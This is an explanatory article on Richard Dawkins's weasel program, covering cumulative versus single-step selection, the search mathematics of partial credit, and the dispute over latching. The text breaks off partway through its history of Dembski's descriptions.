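# The Weasel Program, Latching, and the Objection That a Fixed Target Contains the Answer

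## Dawkins's 1986 demonstration and what it was meant to show

The weasel program is a short computer program that the evolutionary biologist Richard Dawkins described in *The Blind Watchmaker* (1986), a popular book on natural selection. It starts with a random string of 28 letters and spaces, makes copies with occasional errors, keeps the copy most like the *Hamlet* line METHINKS IT IS LIKE A WEASEL, and repeats. It produces the line within a few dozen rounds. Dawkins wanted to show how much faster selection works when it can build on partial success than when every attempt starts from scratch.

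The program fills only about four pages of the book, but people have argued over it ever since. Most of the critics have been creationists or advocates of intelligent design, the view that some features of living things are best explained by an intelligent cause. Some of them claimed that the program froze each letter as soon as it was right, which is now called latching. Their more serious complaint is that a programmer who stores the finished phrase in the program has already supplied the answer. A similar worry applies to AI systems, which engineers also train against fixed scores.

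### The calculation Dawkins was answering

An old argument against Darwin rests mostly on a very large number. Haemoglobin, the red pigment in blood, contains four chains of amino acids, and one such chain has 146 links. Living things commonly use 20 kinds of amino acid, so there are 20¹⁴⁶ possible chains of that length, or roughly 1 followed by 190 zeros. Isaac Asimov called this the haemoglobin number. If haemoglobin could form only by randomly shuffling amino acids, we would never expect to see any.

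Dawkins accepted the arithmetic but objected to how people used it, because it describes a process that no Darwinian believes in. In the previous chapter he had addressed a similar argument by C. E. Raven about cuckoos. The mother cuckoo lays in other birds' nests, and the chick throws out the host's young. Raven held that each habit is useless without the others, so they must all have appeared at once, against astronomical odds. Dawkins denied that the parts are useless on their own, arguing that even a rudimentary eye is better than no eye.

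Dawkins called the process that these calculations describe single-step selection. Each attempt starts from scratch and is discarded unless it is entirely right. His simplest example is a hole that lets small objects through and holds back large ones. The hole produces some order, but it sorts each object only once. Dawkins compared this to opening a combination lock with a single dial, which anyone might do by luck, whereas a living body is more like a lock with an almost uncountable number of dials.

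In cumulative selection, by contrast, each round starts from the best result of the round before, which preserves partial progress. Dawkins thought many of Darwin's critics had missed this. They took the theory to explain living things by chance, when in fact chance only supplies the variations and selection accumulates the useful ones.

To compare the two processes on a small scale he borrowed the monkey who, given enough time, types the works of Shakespeare. He cut the task down to one remark, from the scene in which Hamlet and Polonius discuss the shape of a cloud, and gave the monkey a keyboard with 26 capital letters and a space bar. The remark is 28 characters long. The chance of hitting the right key in the first place is 1 in 27, the chance of getting the first two places right is 1 in 729, and METHINKS alone comes up about once in 280 billion attempts. For the whole line the number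 of possible strings is

27²⁸ ≈ 1.2 × 10⁴⁰

and only one of them is correct. Dawkins had his eleven-month-old daughter type a few lines as a stand-in for the monkey, and then programmed a computer to go on typing at random in her place. Neither got anywhere near Shakespeare.

### How the program works

The second version of the program differs from the random typist only in that it builds on its failed attempts. Dawkins described it in prose and printed no code, but the steps are clear enough.

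1. The computer chooses 28 characters at random. This string is the first parent.
2. It copies the parent many times, with a certain chance of error in the copying. An error is a mutation, and the copies are the parent's offspring.
3. It compares every offspring with the target phrase, METHINKS IT IS LIKE A WEASEL.
4. It picks the offspring that most resembles the target phrase, however slight the resemblance, and makes it the next parent. One round of copying and choosing is a generation.
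5. It goes back to step 2, and stops when the string and the target phrase are identical.

Steps 3 and 4 depend on a fitness function, the rule that scores each candidate and so determines which one becomes the next parent. Dawkins wrote only of resemblance to the target. RationalWiki's *Dawkins weasel* notes that nearly all later versions count the positions where the candidate has the correct character, giving a score from 0 to 28.

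This measure is cruder than the word "resemblance" suggests. It gives no credit for English words or for the right letters in the wrong places. If the target phrase is shifted one place to the right, so that it begins with a space and loses its final L, a human reader will still recognise it immediately. But it scores zero, because no two neighbouring characters in the phrase are the same and so every place now holds a wrong one. All wrong letters also count equally, so a Q where there should be an M scores the same as an N.

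Dawkins printed the winning string at intervals during his first run. The right-hand column below comes from counting the matches place by place.

| Generation | String chosen for breeding | Correct characters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (random start) | `WDLDMNLT DTJBKWIRZREZLMQCO P` | 3 |
| 2 | `WDLTMNLT DTJBSWIRZREZLMQCO P` | 4 |
| 10 | `MDLDMNLS ITJISWHRZREZ MECS P` | 11 |
| 20 | `MELDINLS IT ISWPRKE Z WECSEL` | 20 |
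| 30 | `METHINGS IT ISWLIKE B WECSEL` | 24 |
| 40 | `METHINKS IT IS LIKE I WEASEL` | 27 |
| 43 | `METHINKS IT IS LIKE A WEASEL` | 28 |

The starting string is the first of the lines that the computer had produced as a random typist. When the book prints it again as the parent, it omits the fourth letter, but that letter is wrong in any case, so the score stays the same. In the next generation, the K in the fourteenth place has become an S, the S of IS. The offspring with this change scored higher than its siblings, and every later string descends from it, although, as Dawkins remarked, the improvement is not obvious.

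Dawkins's second run took 64 generations and his third took 41. In the second, 25 of the 28 characters were right by generation 30, and the remaining three took another 34 generations. One of those three was the space between IS and LIKE. The strings he printed for generations 30, 40 and 50 have an S, a B and a J there, all equally wrong.

The first run took about half an hour and finished while Dawkins was at lunch. He blamed the programming language, BASIC, and when he rewrote the program in Pascal it took 11 seconds. He cared more about how these times compared with the time the same computer, working at the same rate, would need to find the phrase by single-step selection. He estimated that at about 10³⁰ years, more than a million million million times the age of the universe.

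Michael Shermer's book *Why Darwin Matters* describes a similar program whose target was another line from *Hamlet*, "To be or not to be". A member of the book forum LibraryThing says it took about 335 tries on average, or 90 seconds on a computer of the time. The member's own reconstruction keeps every matching letter and redraws only the rest, a rule that does not appear in Dawkins's description.

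### What the book leaves out

Dawkins did not specify the number of offspring in each generation, the mutation rate, or how to choose between offspring that tie for the best score, so the program cannot be rebuilt exactly from his description.

Later writers have filled these gaps with their own numbers, which have sometimes been attributed to Dawkins. Ian Musgrave, who rebuilt the program for *Dembski Weasels Out* (2009), a post on The Panda's Thumb, a blog that defends evolutionary biology, ran it with 100 offspring "as per Dawkins". In a footnote to the same post, 100 strings per generation is only an assumption used to calculate the total number of strings. Glenn Branch of the National Center for Science Education (NCSE), an American organisation that defends the teaching of evolution, treats the figure as unspecified. In NCSE's *Weaseling It Right At Last*, he points out that William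 Dembski, the intelligent design advocate who has written most about the program, supplied both numbers himself when he described a version with 100 copies and a 5 per cent chance of error at each character in a 2014 book. The programming tutorial *evolution works*, which took its outline from Wikipedia, uses the same two numbers.

Branch is right that the number 100 does not appear in Dawkins's account of the program. Wesley Elsberry, who works in biology and computing, also notes in The Austringer's *The “Weasel” Saga* that Dawkins never shared the values he used.

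Dawkins's three runs took 43, 64 and 41 generations, but three runs are too few to show which settings he used, because quite different settings can produce runs of about the same length. Musgrave gave each of his 100 offspring a single mutation at a random place, and his three runs took 65, 36 and 100 generations, which is not far from Dawkins's results. Elsberry used 250 offspring, with a 1 in 27 chance of mutation at each character, and his sample run ended after 10,250 strings and 41 generations, the same number of generations as Dawkins's third run.

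Dawkins's timings are one other clue to the number of offspring per generation. To get through 1.2 × 10⁴⁰ strings in 10³⁰ years, a computer has to test about 380 strings a second. In 11 seconds it would test about 4,200, which over 43 generations is just under 100 offspring each, so Musgrave's number may well be close to the truth. The estimate is weak, though, because Dawkins rounded his 10³⁰ years to the nearest convenient power of ten and did not say whether "the same rate" meant that of the Pascal version or the BASIC one. If he meant BASIC, the same calculation gives about 16,000 offspring per generation, which is hard to believe of a small home computer in the 1980s.

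Nobody can check the original code. When the intelligent design writer Denyse O'Leary offered a prize for it, Musgrave replied in *Of Weasels and weasling* (The Panda's Thumb, 2009) that people had already asked Dawkins for the code and that it no longer existed.

The number of offspring and the mutation rate affect how the program behaves. Once most of the string is right, a copying error is more likely to spoil a correct letter than to fix a wrong one, so a program with few offspring and a high mutation rate can go backwards. Elsberry stresses that the bare description does not guarantee that the program will ever finish. Dawkins's runs did finish, from which Elsberry infers that Dawkins chose workable values. These settings also bear on the dispute about latching, because they determine how often a correct letter visibly disappears.

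The rule for ties matters less. Late in a run, many generations contain no offspring that improves on the parent, and several offspring share the top score but differ in their wrong letters. Elsberry's program keeps the first of these it finds. Since the copies are in no particular order, this amounts to a random choice, and it affects only which wrong letter fills a place that is wrong anyway. Branch calls both the missing numbers and the missing rule unimportant, and he is surely right for the lesson Dawkins wanted to teach, because runs of 40 and 400 generations both look instantaneous next to 10³⁰ years.

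### Dawkins's caveat

On the next page, Dawkins warned readers about the comparison. He wrote that the model is good for explaining the difference between single-step and cumulative selection, but that it is "misleading in important ways". One problem is that the program selects phrases in each generation by their resemblance to a distant target, which life does not have. Selection in nature depends on whether an animal survives and reproduces now. If a lineage seems in hindsight to have been heading somewhere, that is a by-product of many generations of short-term selection. Creationist critics have often quoted this passage against him.

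Dawkins's claim was conditional. He argued that evolution by single-step selection would never have got anywhere, but that if blind natural forces could set up the conditions for cumulative selection, the results might be remarkable. He used clouds to explain these conditions. A cloud may briefly look like a weasel, but nothing accumulates from one cloud to the next. For that to happen, clouds would need to spawn daughter clouds that resembled their parent more than they resembled other clouds, and a cloud's chances of surviving and spawning would have to depend on its shape.

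The weasel program meets both conditions because its programmer built them in. It can therefore show what follows when they hold, but it is no evidence that nature meets them. Dawkins believed that nature does, but the case for that has to come from biology. The TalkOrigins Archive's *Claim CF011.1*, an entry in a catalogue of replies to creationist arguments, makes a similar distinction, saying that the simulation demonstrates selection and that people who apply it to evolution as a whole misread the book.

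In *The Invention of an Algorithmic Biology*, Seth Bullock (2006) gives a mixed verdict on teaching selection with a visible target. He credits the program with taking the mystery out of natural selection by reducing it to a recipe that any reader or machine can follow. But he suggests that it may also cause some confusion about selection in nature, which does not aim at anything arranged beforehand.

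### Biomorphs and spider webs

Dawkins's own remedy, which takes up the rest of the chapter and much more space than the weasel, is a second program that breeds drawings he called biomorphs. The computer draws a vertical line, splits it into two branches, splits each branch again, and so on. Nine whole numbers serve as genes, controlling features such as the angle and length of the branches and how many times they divide. Each child differs from its parent by one step, up or down, in a single gene, so a parent has 18 possible children. The computer shows a litter of them, and a person picks the one to breed from.

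The biomorph program contains no target phrase or picture of a finished biomorph, and Dawkins mostly chose which biomorphs to breed by whim. The weasel program copies and scores the same string, whereas in the biomorph program the computer copies genes and a human judges bodies, which is closer to how animals breed.

Dawkins expected his biomorph program to produce trees, but within 29 generations of a single dot he had bred shapes very like insects. He had no way to record their genes and lost them when he switched the computer off. He then tried to breed the insects again, the only time he bred toward a distant target. Although he had pictures of them and all their ancestors, he took several wrong turns before he found them or something close to them. If each of the nine genes can take values from −9 to 9, there are 19⁹ possible biomorphs, about 320 billion, and he could not reliably judge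 from a likeness on the screen which way to go. The Weasel program avoids this difficulty because every correct letter adds to the score, whatever the other letters are.

Dawkins admitted that biomorphs have a weakness too. A person who chooses drawings by eye is practising artificial selection, as a dog breeder does. In nature no one chooses, and some bodies die sooner than others. He thought a proper simulation would put biomorphs in a hostile world with predators and competitors, and let the reasons for survival emerge without the programmer building them in, but he doubted he had the skill to write it. As a more modest experiment, he planned to put the computer in his garden and let bees and butterflies choose among coloured shapes by bumping into the screen.

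The biomorph program has lasted longer than its predecessor. Dawkins sold a version of it, and many readers wrote their own. In *Richard Dawkins reflects on the development of Watchmaker Suite*, he recalls sending all his old Pascal code to Alan Canon, an enthusiast in Kentucky who wanted to get it running again.

Dawkins returned to the problem of the target in a later book, *Climbing Mount Improbable*, using programs that other people had written to evolve spider webs. These programs vary how a simulated spider builds its web and breed from the webs that catch more simulated flies. No person selects the webs, and the programs store no picture of a good one. The programmer still chooses catching flies as the criterion, but does not have to know beforehand which shape of web will catch them best.

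## Why credit for partial matches makes the search fast

A spider-web program evaluates a web by counting the flies it catches. The weasel program gets information about its phrase in the same indirect way, by submitting a string and receiving a score. Computer scientists call whatever evaluates the candidates in such a search an oracle, and they judge the search by how many candidates it submits before finding a right one. The weasel program and the random typist both fill 28 places from the same 27 characters in search of the same phrase, but the weasel program gets more information back for each string.

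Finding METHINKS IT IS LIKE A WEASEL takes anywhere from about 10⁴⁰ tries to fewer than 250, depending on what information the oracle gives. It could mark the whole string only as right or wrong, give the number of characters that match, or pick out the best of a litter of offspring without giving a number.

### Marking only the whole string

If each guess is marked only "right" or "wrong", a wrong guess eliminates one string out of 1.2 × 10⁴⁰ and gives no hint about the rest. A string with 27 correct characters gets the same mark as a string with none.

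No search method can avoid this. Carola Doerr's *Complexity Theory for Discrete Black-Box Optimization Heuristics* (2018) surveys what mathematicians have proved about searches that get information only by submitting candidates. One of its examples is the Needle problem, in which a single string scores 1 and all others score 0. With N candidates, the best possible search tries them in random order without repeating any, and needs (N + 1)/2 tries on average. A search that keeps no record of what it has already tried needs N tries on average.

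For the weasel phrase, that comes to 6 × 10³⁹ tries with a perfect memory and 1.2 × 10⁴⁰ without one. Dawkins's random typist had no memory, but a perfect one would only have halved the time.

### Why the waits add up instead of multiplying

Now suppose the score counts matching characters. The simplest program that can use this score makes one child each round by replacing the character at a random position with one of the 26 others. If the child scores no worse than its parent, it becomes the new parent. Otherwise the program discards it.

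Suppose that k characters are wrong. To gain one, the program has to pick one of the k wrong places, which has a chance of k/28, and then the one correct character out of 26. The chance of both is k/728, so on average the next gain takes 728/k tries. Nothing else that happens in the meantime matters. A change that spoils a correct character lowers the score, and the program rejects it. A change from one wrong character to another leaves the score where it was. The number of wrong characters therefore never rises, and the expected total is the sum of the separate waits:

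728/k + 728/(k − 1) + … + 728/2 + 728/1

For a phrase of length L and an alphabet of N characters, this is

L(N − 1)H_k, where H_k = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/k

If all 28 characters are wrong at the start, H₂₈ is about 3.927 and the program needs 2,859 tries on average. A random string usually has a match or two, which brings the average down to about 2,830. The average is 2,778 from the string Dawkins printed as his first parent, which has three characters correct.

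The random typist needs all 28 characters to come right in the same attempt, so the odds against each of them multiply. With credit for partial matches, the characters can come right one at a time, and the waiting times add instead. The gap grows quickly with length. Doubling the phrase to 56 characters squares the number of possible strings, to about 1.4 × 10⁸⁰, but raises the expected number of tries for the one-child program from 2,859 to about 6,700.

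Starting with every character wrong, the program finds its first correct one after 26 tries on average, but the last one takes 728. The last three together take about 1,335 tries, nearly half of the total. Dawkins's second run was similarly slow to finish.

Doerr, Doerr and Kötzing (2016), in *The Right Mutation Strength for Multi-Valued Decision Variables*, proved this formula. For strings of length n in which each place can take r values, the expected number of rounds from a given start is exactly n(r − 1)H_k, where k is the number of places that differ from the target. Their scoring is finer than the weasel program's because their values are numbers, and a wrong value counts as a larger error the further it is from the right one. If the weasel program scored this way, an N in place of an M would be a smaller error than a Q.

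The finer score does not speed up the one-child program, because the program replaces a character with a random one, which is no more likely to be right if the old one was close. The proof by Doerr and colleagues counts only the wrong places, so the expected time is the same as with a plain count of matches. When they made small steps through the alphabet more likely than large ones, the mutations could exploit the finer score, and the time grew only with powers of the logarithm of the number of values r, rather than in proportion to r.

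Their paper also covers a program that gives every place its own 1 in n chance of changing, which is closer to Dawkins's copying errors. The expected time is then e(r − 1)n ln n plus smaller terms, where e is about 2.718. The factor e arises because, late in the search, a useful change counts only if the copy leaves all the correct characters unchanged, as about 37 per cent of copies do. For the weasel phrase, adding up the waits as before gives at most about 7,600 tries.

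Measured runs fall in the same range. Elsberry (2008), in *Dembski and Marks Are Still Mischaracterizing Dawkins' "Weasel"*, reported that his version of the program beat random search by a factor of 2.9 × 10³⁵, based on 8.3 × 10³⁸ tries for random search. Dividing the number of tries by that factor gives roughly 2,900 strings for his program. The close agreement with 2,859 is partly luck, because his program bred from the best of a batch and he counted only distinct strings.

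### Choosing the best of a litter

Dawkins's program uses match counts only to choose the next parent. It would run the same way if an oracle identified the best offspring without revealing the counts.

There is a limit to how fast any program of this kind can be. The argument for it is a simple count rather than a published theorem about the weasel program, and anyone can check the steps by hand. Imagine drawing all the random numbers in advance: the starting string, every copying error that each offspring will suffer in each generation, and the order in which to settle ties. The target phrase can then influence the run at only one point, the choice of which offspring to breed from. With m offspring, a generation can turn out in at most m ways. Two generations can turn out in at most m² ways, and G generations in at most m^G. So however many target phrases we try with these same random numbers,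 the program can end up at no more than m^G different strings. For it to be capable of reaching every possible phrase, we need

m^G ≥ 27²⁸, or G ≥ 133.1 / log₂ m

With 100 offspring, 20 generations allow 100²⁰ = 10⁴⁰ outcomes, slightly fewer than the 1.2 × 10⁴⁰ possible phrases, so the program needs at least 21 generations. With 10 offspring, 40 generations also allow 10⁴⁰ outcomes, so it needs at least 41.

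A program can also find the phrase before its last generation, so the count should include every string it might pass through on the way. This raises the totals to 1.01 × 10⁴⁰ and 1.11 × 10⁴⁰, which are still too small. If the program may keep the parent as well, it has one more option in each generation, and the minimum drops slightly, to 20 and 39 generations.

| Offspring per generation | Most that one choice can contribute | Fewest generations | Strings scored by then |
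|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.3 bits | 41 | 410 |
| 100 | 6.6 bits | 21 | 2,100 |
| 250 | 8.0 bits | 17 | 4,250 |
| 1,000 | 10.0 bits | 14 | 14,000 |

A bit is the information in one yes-or-no answer when both answers are equally likely. Singling out one phrase among 27²⁸ takes 133.1 bits, because 2 to the power 133.1 is about 27²⁸. The starting string and the copying errors contribute none of these bits, since the program generates both without using the target. All 133 bits must come from the choices of parent, and each choice among 100 offspring can contribute at most log₂ 100, or 6.6 bits.

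The bound applies to every target phrase. The program starts from a random string and treats all characters alike, so no target is easier to find than any other. Its chance of finding a given phrase within G generations is therefore at most the number of strings it could have reached, divided by 27²⁸. With 100 offspring per generation and 19 generations, that chance is less than 1 per cent.

We can use the same reasoning to infer a little about the settings Dawkins never published. His third run took 41 generations. With eight offspring per generation, the chance of finishing that quickly is at most about 1 in 1,000, so he almost certainly used more than eight.

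Actual runs take longer than the minimum set by the bound. Elsberry's run with 250 offspring took 41 generations, compared with a minimum of 17. Choosing among 250 offspring would yield 8 bits only if each were equally likely to be selected, but most offspring in the weasel program are poor candidates or tie with their siblings. Suppose that each of 100 offspring has exactly one changed character, so that no generation can gain more than one correct character. When all 28 characters are wrong, the chance that at least one offspring improves on the parent is 98 per cent. When only one is wrong, the chance falls to 13 per cent, and correcting it takes about eight generations on average.

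Mathematicians have proved similar limits for OneMax, the standard test problem in this field. The usual version is the weasel program's task with a two-character alphabet. The target is a hidden string of n zeros and ones, and the score is the number of places that match. According to *OneMax in Black-Box Models with Several Restrictions* (2015), a search that keeps one parent, makes λ offspring per generation and learns only how the strings rank needs a number of generations proportional to n/log λ. This limit has the same form as the bound above. The paper also shows that a well-designed search can come within a constant factor of the limit, though it does not make its offspring by random copying errors.

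Larger litters therefore bring diminishing returns. Going from 10 offspring to 100 roughly halves the minimum number of generations, but the program scores about five times as many strings. *Parallel Black-Box Complexity with Tail Bounds* (2019) gives a general limit of this kind for searches that make each new string from a single earlier one and don't inherently favor particular places or characters. *General lower bounds for evolutionary algorithms* (Teytaud and Gelly, 2006) gives a related limit for searches among continuous quantities. In any such search that only compares candidates, the logarithm of the distance from the best solution can shrink at a steady rate at best.

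### How few guesses the number of matches allows

A search that uses the exact number of matches and remembers its earlier guesses can find the phrase in far fewer than 2,859 tries. The problem is then a large game of Mastermind, in which one player hides a row of coloured pegs and the other tries to work it out from scored guesses. In this version, the row has 28 places, there are 27 colours, and the guesser learns only how many pegs have the right colour in the right place.

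Each score is a whole number from 0 to 28, so it has 29 possible values and can contribute at most log₂ 29, or 4.86, bits. Identifying the phrase takes 133.1 bits, and 133.1 divided by 4.86 is 27.4, so no method can guarantee identifying every phrase with fewer than 28 guesses.

Goodrich (2009), in *On the Algorithmic Complexity of the Mastermind Game with Black-Peg Results*, gives a method that never needs more than 222 guesses for a phrase of this size. It first guesses strings of a single repeated character. A string of 28 Es scores 4, because the phrase contains four Es, while a string of Qs scores 0, which rules out Q. Twelve different characters remain. The method then splits the phrase in the middle and finds how many of each character are in each half. For example, fourteen Es followed by fourteen As score 3, because the left half contains one E and the right half contains two As.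 Eleven such guesses, combined with the totals from the first step, determine what each half contains. The method keeps halving the pieces in this way until each contains only one kind of character.

The exact minimum for the weasel phrase is probably not known, but Martinsson (2022), in *Optimal schemes for combinatorial query problems with integer feedback*, settled how it grows. With n places and k ≥ 2 colours, the minimum number of guesses, when each guess may depend on the earlier answers, is

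Θ(n log k / log n + k)

The Θ means that the minimum lies between two fixed multiples of the expression in brackets. The first term is the information the guesser has to collect, divided by the most information one answer can contain. The second term is needed because a guesser who has not yet placed a colour correctly cannot distinguish it from any other untried colour.

The weasel phrase is very close to the case of Mastermind that took mathematicians longest to settle, where there are as many colours as places. In 1983 Vašek Chvátal had a method whose number of guesses grew as n log n, and no one reached the lower limit, a multiple of n, until *Mastermind with a Linear Number of Queries* (2020) did. This case is difficult because a random guess reveals so little. With 27 characters and 28 places, a random guess usually scores 0, 1 or 2, and the score provides on average only about 1.9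 of the possible 4.86 bits. A good player has to use earlier scores to construct guesses whose scores are harder to predict.

Critics of Dawkins have drawn attention to this gap. In *New Peer-Reviewed ID Paper*, Dembski (2010) announced an article he had written with Winston Ewert, George Montañez and Robert Marks. It compared ways of getting information from an oracle that counts matches. They found that blind search did worst, evolutionary search did better but was "relatively inefficient", and a method that tracks how often each character occurs did better still.

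The ranking is correct, but the gaps between the methods differ enormously in size. Goodrich's method is about 13 times faster than the one-child program, which is about 4 × 10³⁶ times faster than blind search. Almost all of the gain comes from giving any credit for partial matches, and very little from using that credit skilfully.

Estimation-of-distribution algorithms store a probability for each character at each place, rather than a single parent, and adjust these probabilities as they go. Adak and Witt (2025), in *Improved Runtime Analysis of a Multi-Valued Compact Genetic Algorithm*, showed that one such algorithm very probably solves the problem within a constant multiple of nr log n log r tries when, as in the weasel program, each character is simply right or wrong. This bound is weaker than the formula for the one-child program by a factor of log r. Scores that also give credit for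 nearly right values are harder to analyse, and *Runtime Analysis of a Compact Genetic Algorithm on a Truly Multi-valued OneMax* (2026) obtains a comparable bound only for alphabets that are small relative to the length of the string.

### Taking the partial credit away

The weasel program loses its speed if the complete phrase scores 1 and every other string scores 0. The program still stores the phrase, copies its parent with errors and picks the best of the offspring. But the offspring now all tie at 0, so it picks one at random, and the string wanders among 1.2 × 10⁴⁰ possibilities. This is the Needle problem again, and breeding does no better at it than typing at random.

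Partial credit can also be too coarse. If the score counted only complete words, METHINKS would have to appear all at once. Even if the rest of the phrase were already correct and the program tried a fresh set of letters for that word every time, it would need about 280 billion tries on average, as many as the random typist would need to type it. At 380 strings a second, the rate Dawkins's timings suggest for the Pascal version, that would take more than 23 years.

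A gap in partial credit near the target similarly slows the search. Doerr describes a family of test problems called Jump, which score strings of zeros and ones as OneMax does, except that any string within ℓ characters of the target scores 0 unless it is the target itself. A program that keeps one parent and makes one child at a time reaches the edge of the gap easily, but then has to correct the last ℓ + 1 characters in a single step. Its expected time grows as n to the power ℓ + 1.

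Withholding partial credit slows the search even more with 27 characters. If the one-child program, in which each character has a 1 in 28 chance of changing, withholds credit only from strings with exactly one wrong character, it gets stuck with two wrong characters. It then has to correct both in the same copy, which takes about 1.4 million tries on average. Each additional character that must be corrected in the same copy multiplies that wait by about 700.

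## Latching: what it means, what Dawkins's program did and how much it matters

In the breeding programs described so far, copying errors affect correct and incorrect letters alike, and a correct letter lasts only because offspring that lose it usually score lower than their siblings. For about fifteen years, Dembski described Dawkins's program differently, saying that each letter latches, or locks, once it is correct. In 2009, critics argued with him about this on several blogs.

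### Latching, elitism and a clean printout

Latching is a rule that mutation never changes a letter once it is correct. To follow this rule, a program needs to identify which letters are correct, and a total score doesn't provide that information.

Under elitism, the program keeps the parent unless an offspring scores higher, so the best score never falls. This rule requires only total scores. A correct letter can still be lost, because an offspring that corrects two letters and spoils another scores one more than its parent and replaces it.

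Dawkins's description contains neither rule. His program breeds from the best of the offspring, and nothing in the book says that the parent competes with them. When every offspring is worse than the parent, the best of them still becomes the next parent and the score drops, which is called a step-back.

All of these programs can produce a printout in which no correct letter disappears. Latching guarantees this, while elitism and plain selection from a large litter make it likely because correct letters are then rarely lost. A letter can also be lost and regained between two printed lines, in which case the printout doesn't show the loss.

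Latching and elitism look the same in the successive parents if each offspring differs from its parent in a single letter. An offspring that loses a correct letter then always scores lower than its parent, so under elitism it never replaces the parent. The successive parents keep every correct letter, although copying errors still spoil correct letters in the offspring. Two of the programs in the dispute work this way.

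### What latching would save

Dembski and Marks (2009), in *Conservation of Information in Search*, call the latching procedure partitioned search. It guesses all 28 characters, keeps whichever are correct, redraws all the others, and repeats. In their worked example the first guess has two correct characters, and redrawing the other 26 adds five more. (It actually adds six, since they overlook the A before WEASEL.)

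With 27 characters to draw from, any one letter is still wrong after Q tries with probability (26/27)^Q. The letters do not affect one another, so the chance that all 28 are right by then is

(1 − (26/27)^Q)²⁸

This comes to 49.6 per cent after 98 tries and 50.9 per cent after 99. The average is higher, at about 105 tries, because a few runs take much longer.

The one-child program of the last section needs 2,859 tries on average, about 27 times as many. Latching accounts for only part of the difference. If the one-child program left correct letters alone and always changed a wrong one, each gain would take 26 tries on average throughout the run, and 28 gains would take 728. So latching alone makes the program about four times as fast.

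The rest of the improvement, from 728 tries to 105, comes from redrawing every wrong letter at once. Latching makes this safe, because a program that redrew every letter without protecting the correct ones would be typing at random.

A searcher who can see which letters are right can find the phrase without relying on luck. Dembski and Marks point out that one can guess a string of As, then a string of Bs, and so on, freezing the matches each time. With 27 characters, this identifies a phrase of any length in at most 26 guesses, since any position still unmatched must hold the 27th character. Goodrich's method, which uses only the number of matches, may take 222 guesses.

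### How often an unprotected program loses ground

Musgrave's version of the weasel program puts a randomly drawn character at one random place in each offspring. Suppose the phrase has 28 places, the alphabet has 27 characters and k letters are right. An offspring is worse than its parent if the mutation lands on a right letter, which has a chance of k/28, and the draw then produces one of the 26 wrong characters, which has a chance of 26/27. For a step-back, this has to happen to all m offspring in the generation:

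(k/28 × 26/27)^m

With 27 letters right, that simplifies to (26/28)^m. For three litter sizes, the table gives this chance, the chance of finding the last letter, and the average number of generations the program takes to finish from there.

| Offspring per generation | Chance of finding the last letter | Chance of a step-back | Generations to finish | Generations to finish if the parent may survive |
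|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 3.9% | 11% | 74 | 26 |
| 50 | 6.4% | 2.5% | 19 | 16 |
| 100 | 12% | 0.06% | 8 | 8 |

With 30 offspring, a program that is one letter short of the target is nearly three times as likely to slip back as to finish, and it may go up and down many times. With 100 offspring it almost never slips, so keeping the parent makes no practical difference. Slips happen almost entirely near the end of the run. With 20 letters right, the chance of one is about 1 in 75,000 even with 30 offspring.

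A high mutation rate has the same effect as a small litter. In Dawkins's description, any character may change in copying, so an offspring can have several errors. If each character changes with probability μ, an offspring keeps all of its parent's k correct letters with probability (1 − μ)^k. With 27 letters right and 100 offspring, about 76 offspring keep all 27 at a mutation rate of 1 per cent, about 25 at 5 per cent and about six at 10 per cent. At 20 per cent, about one such offspring appears every four generations.

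At that rate the program stalls long before it has 27 letters right. A rough calculation for 100 offspring suggests that it stalls around 18 or 19 correct letters. Below that point the best offspring is more likely to be better than its parent than worse, and above it the best offspring is more likely to be worse. The program could still finish through a long enough run of luck, but that would take far more generations than anyone would wait. A latched program has no such ceiling because it mutates only letters that are already wrong, so raising the mutation rate speeds it up.

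In *The Real Weasel in JavaScript*, Elsberry suggests using 30 offspring and an 8 per cent mutation rate to see step-backs happen. He reports that most runs at these settings contain at least one, as the formula predicts. Once 27 letters are right, about 3.6 per cent of generations contain no offspring that keeps them all, and the last letter typically takes a hundred generations or more to appear.

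With a lower mutation rate, step-backs almost disappear. *Dembski haplessly admits to plagiarism?* (2010), a blog post on the dispute, analyses a later variant of the program by the origin-of-life researcher Michael Yarus. The program breeds a 63-character phrase with 200 offspring and a mutation rate of just under 1 per cent. On average, 109 of the offspring are perfect copies of the parent. The chance that a generation contains none is about 10⁻⁶⁸, so adding elitism would have no observable effect.

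### Measured comparisons

Elsberry had already compared latched and unlatched programs in *Dembski and Marks Are Still Mischaracterizing Dawkins' "Weasel"*. He ran each program 100 times at every mutation rate and counted the distinct strings each run examined before finding the phrase. The unlatched program needed two to three times as many strings as the latched one until the mutation rate was high enough that offspring were likely to have two or more changed letters. Above that rate, the ratio rose to slightly more than ten.

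Elsberry's latched program never finished with fewer than 338 distinct strings, and he thought this hard to reconcile with the 98 queries that Dembski and Marks had calculated. They were probably counting different things. The formula for partitioned search gives a chance of success of about one half at 98 queries, and that procedure makes a single string per round and redraws every wrong letter in it. Elsberry's program had a mutation rate, so a wrong letter often stayed unchanged. His ratio of two or three is the fairer measure of latching because it compares two programs that are otherwise alike, whereas the factor of 27 also includes the benefit of redrawing every wrong letter.

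David Winter, in The Atavism's *On the effects of locking weasels* (2009), also averaged 100 runs and varied the litter size as well as the mutation rate. With 100 offspring and a 1 per cent mutation rate, latching made a small but statistically significant difference. The latched and unlatched versions stayed close up to about 3 per cent. Above 5 per cent the unlatched program began to slow, and above 10 per cent it could lose progress, which he illustrated with a plot of one run at 20 per cent. When he kept the rate at 10 per cent and raised the litter to 1,000, the difference was no longer significant, because with that many offspring some are likely to keep every correct letter even at a high mutation rate.

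Musgrave's comparison of locked and unlocked runs, in The Panda's Thumb's *Weasles on Parade* (2009), was too small to measure the effect of latching reliably. He made only four runs of each kind. He reported that "locked" runs finished about 20 per cent sooner, a difference that was not statistically significant, and that serious wavering appeared only near the end of runs with 30 offspring. Single runs of his program vary a great deal; he elsewhere reported runs of 73, 98, 128 and 187 generations with 50 offspring. For the full phrase and 30 offspring, the formula above implies that step-backs add roughly 50 generations to a run that would otherwise take about 110, and four runs of each kind could easily miss a difference that large.

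He also did not test latching. He found it too awkward to program, so he used elitism, keeping an unmutated copy of the parent among the candidates. Because each offspring has one mutation, the surviving strings look latched. But most late mutations still fall on letters that are already right, so the program takes much longer than it would with true latching.

### The evidence about Dawkins's own program

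Branch's history for NCSE starts in 1999, with Dembski's essay "Explaining Specified Complexity". Dembski wrote that the program randomly alters all the characters in the starting string, leaves any that match, and then alters only those that still differ. He repeated the description almost word for word in a paper at a Baylor University conference in April 2000.

This procedure has no set of offspring to select from and no mutation rate. Without latching, it would be the same as typing at random. Anyone who pictured Dawkins's program this way would naturally conclude that latching made it work.

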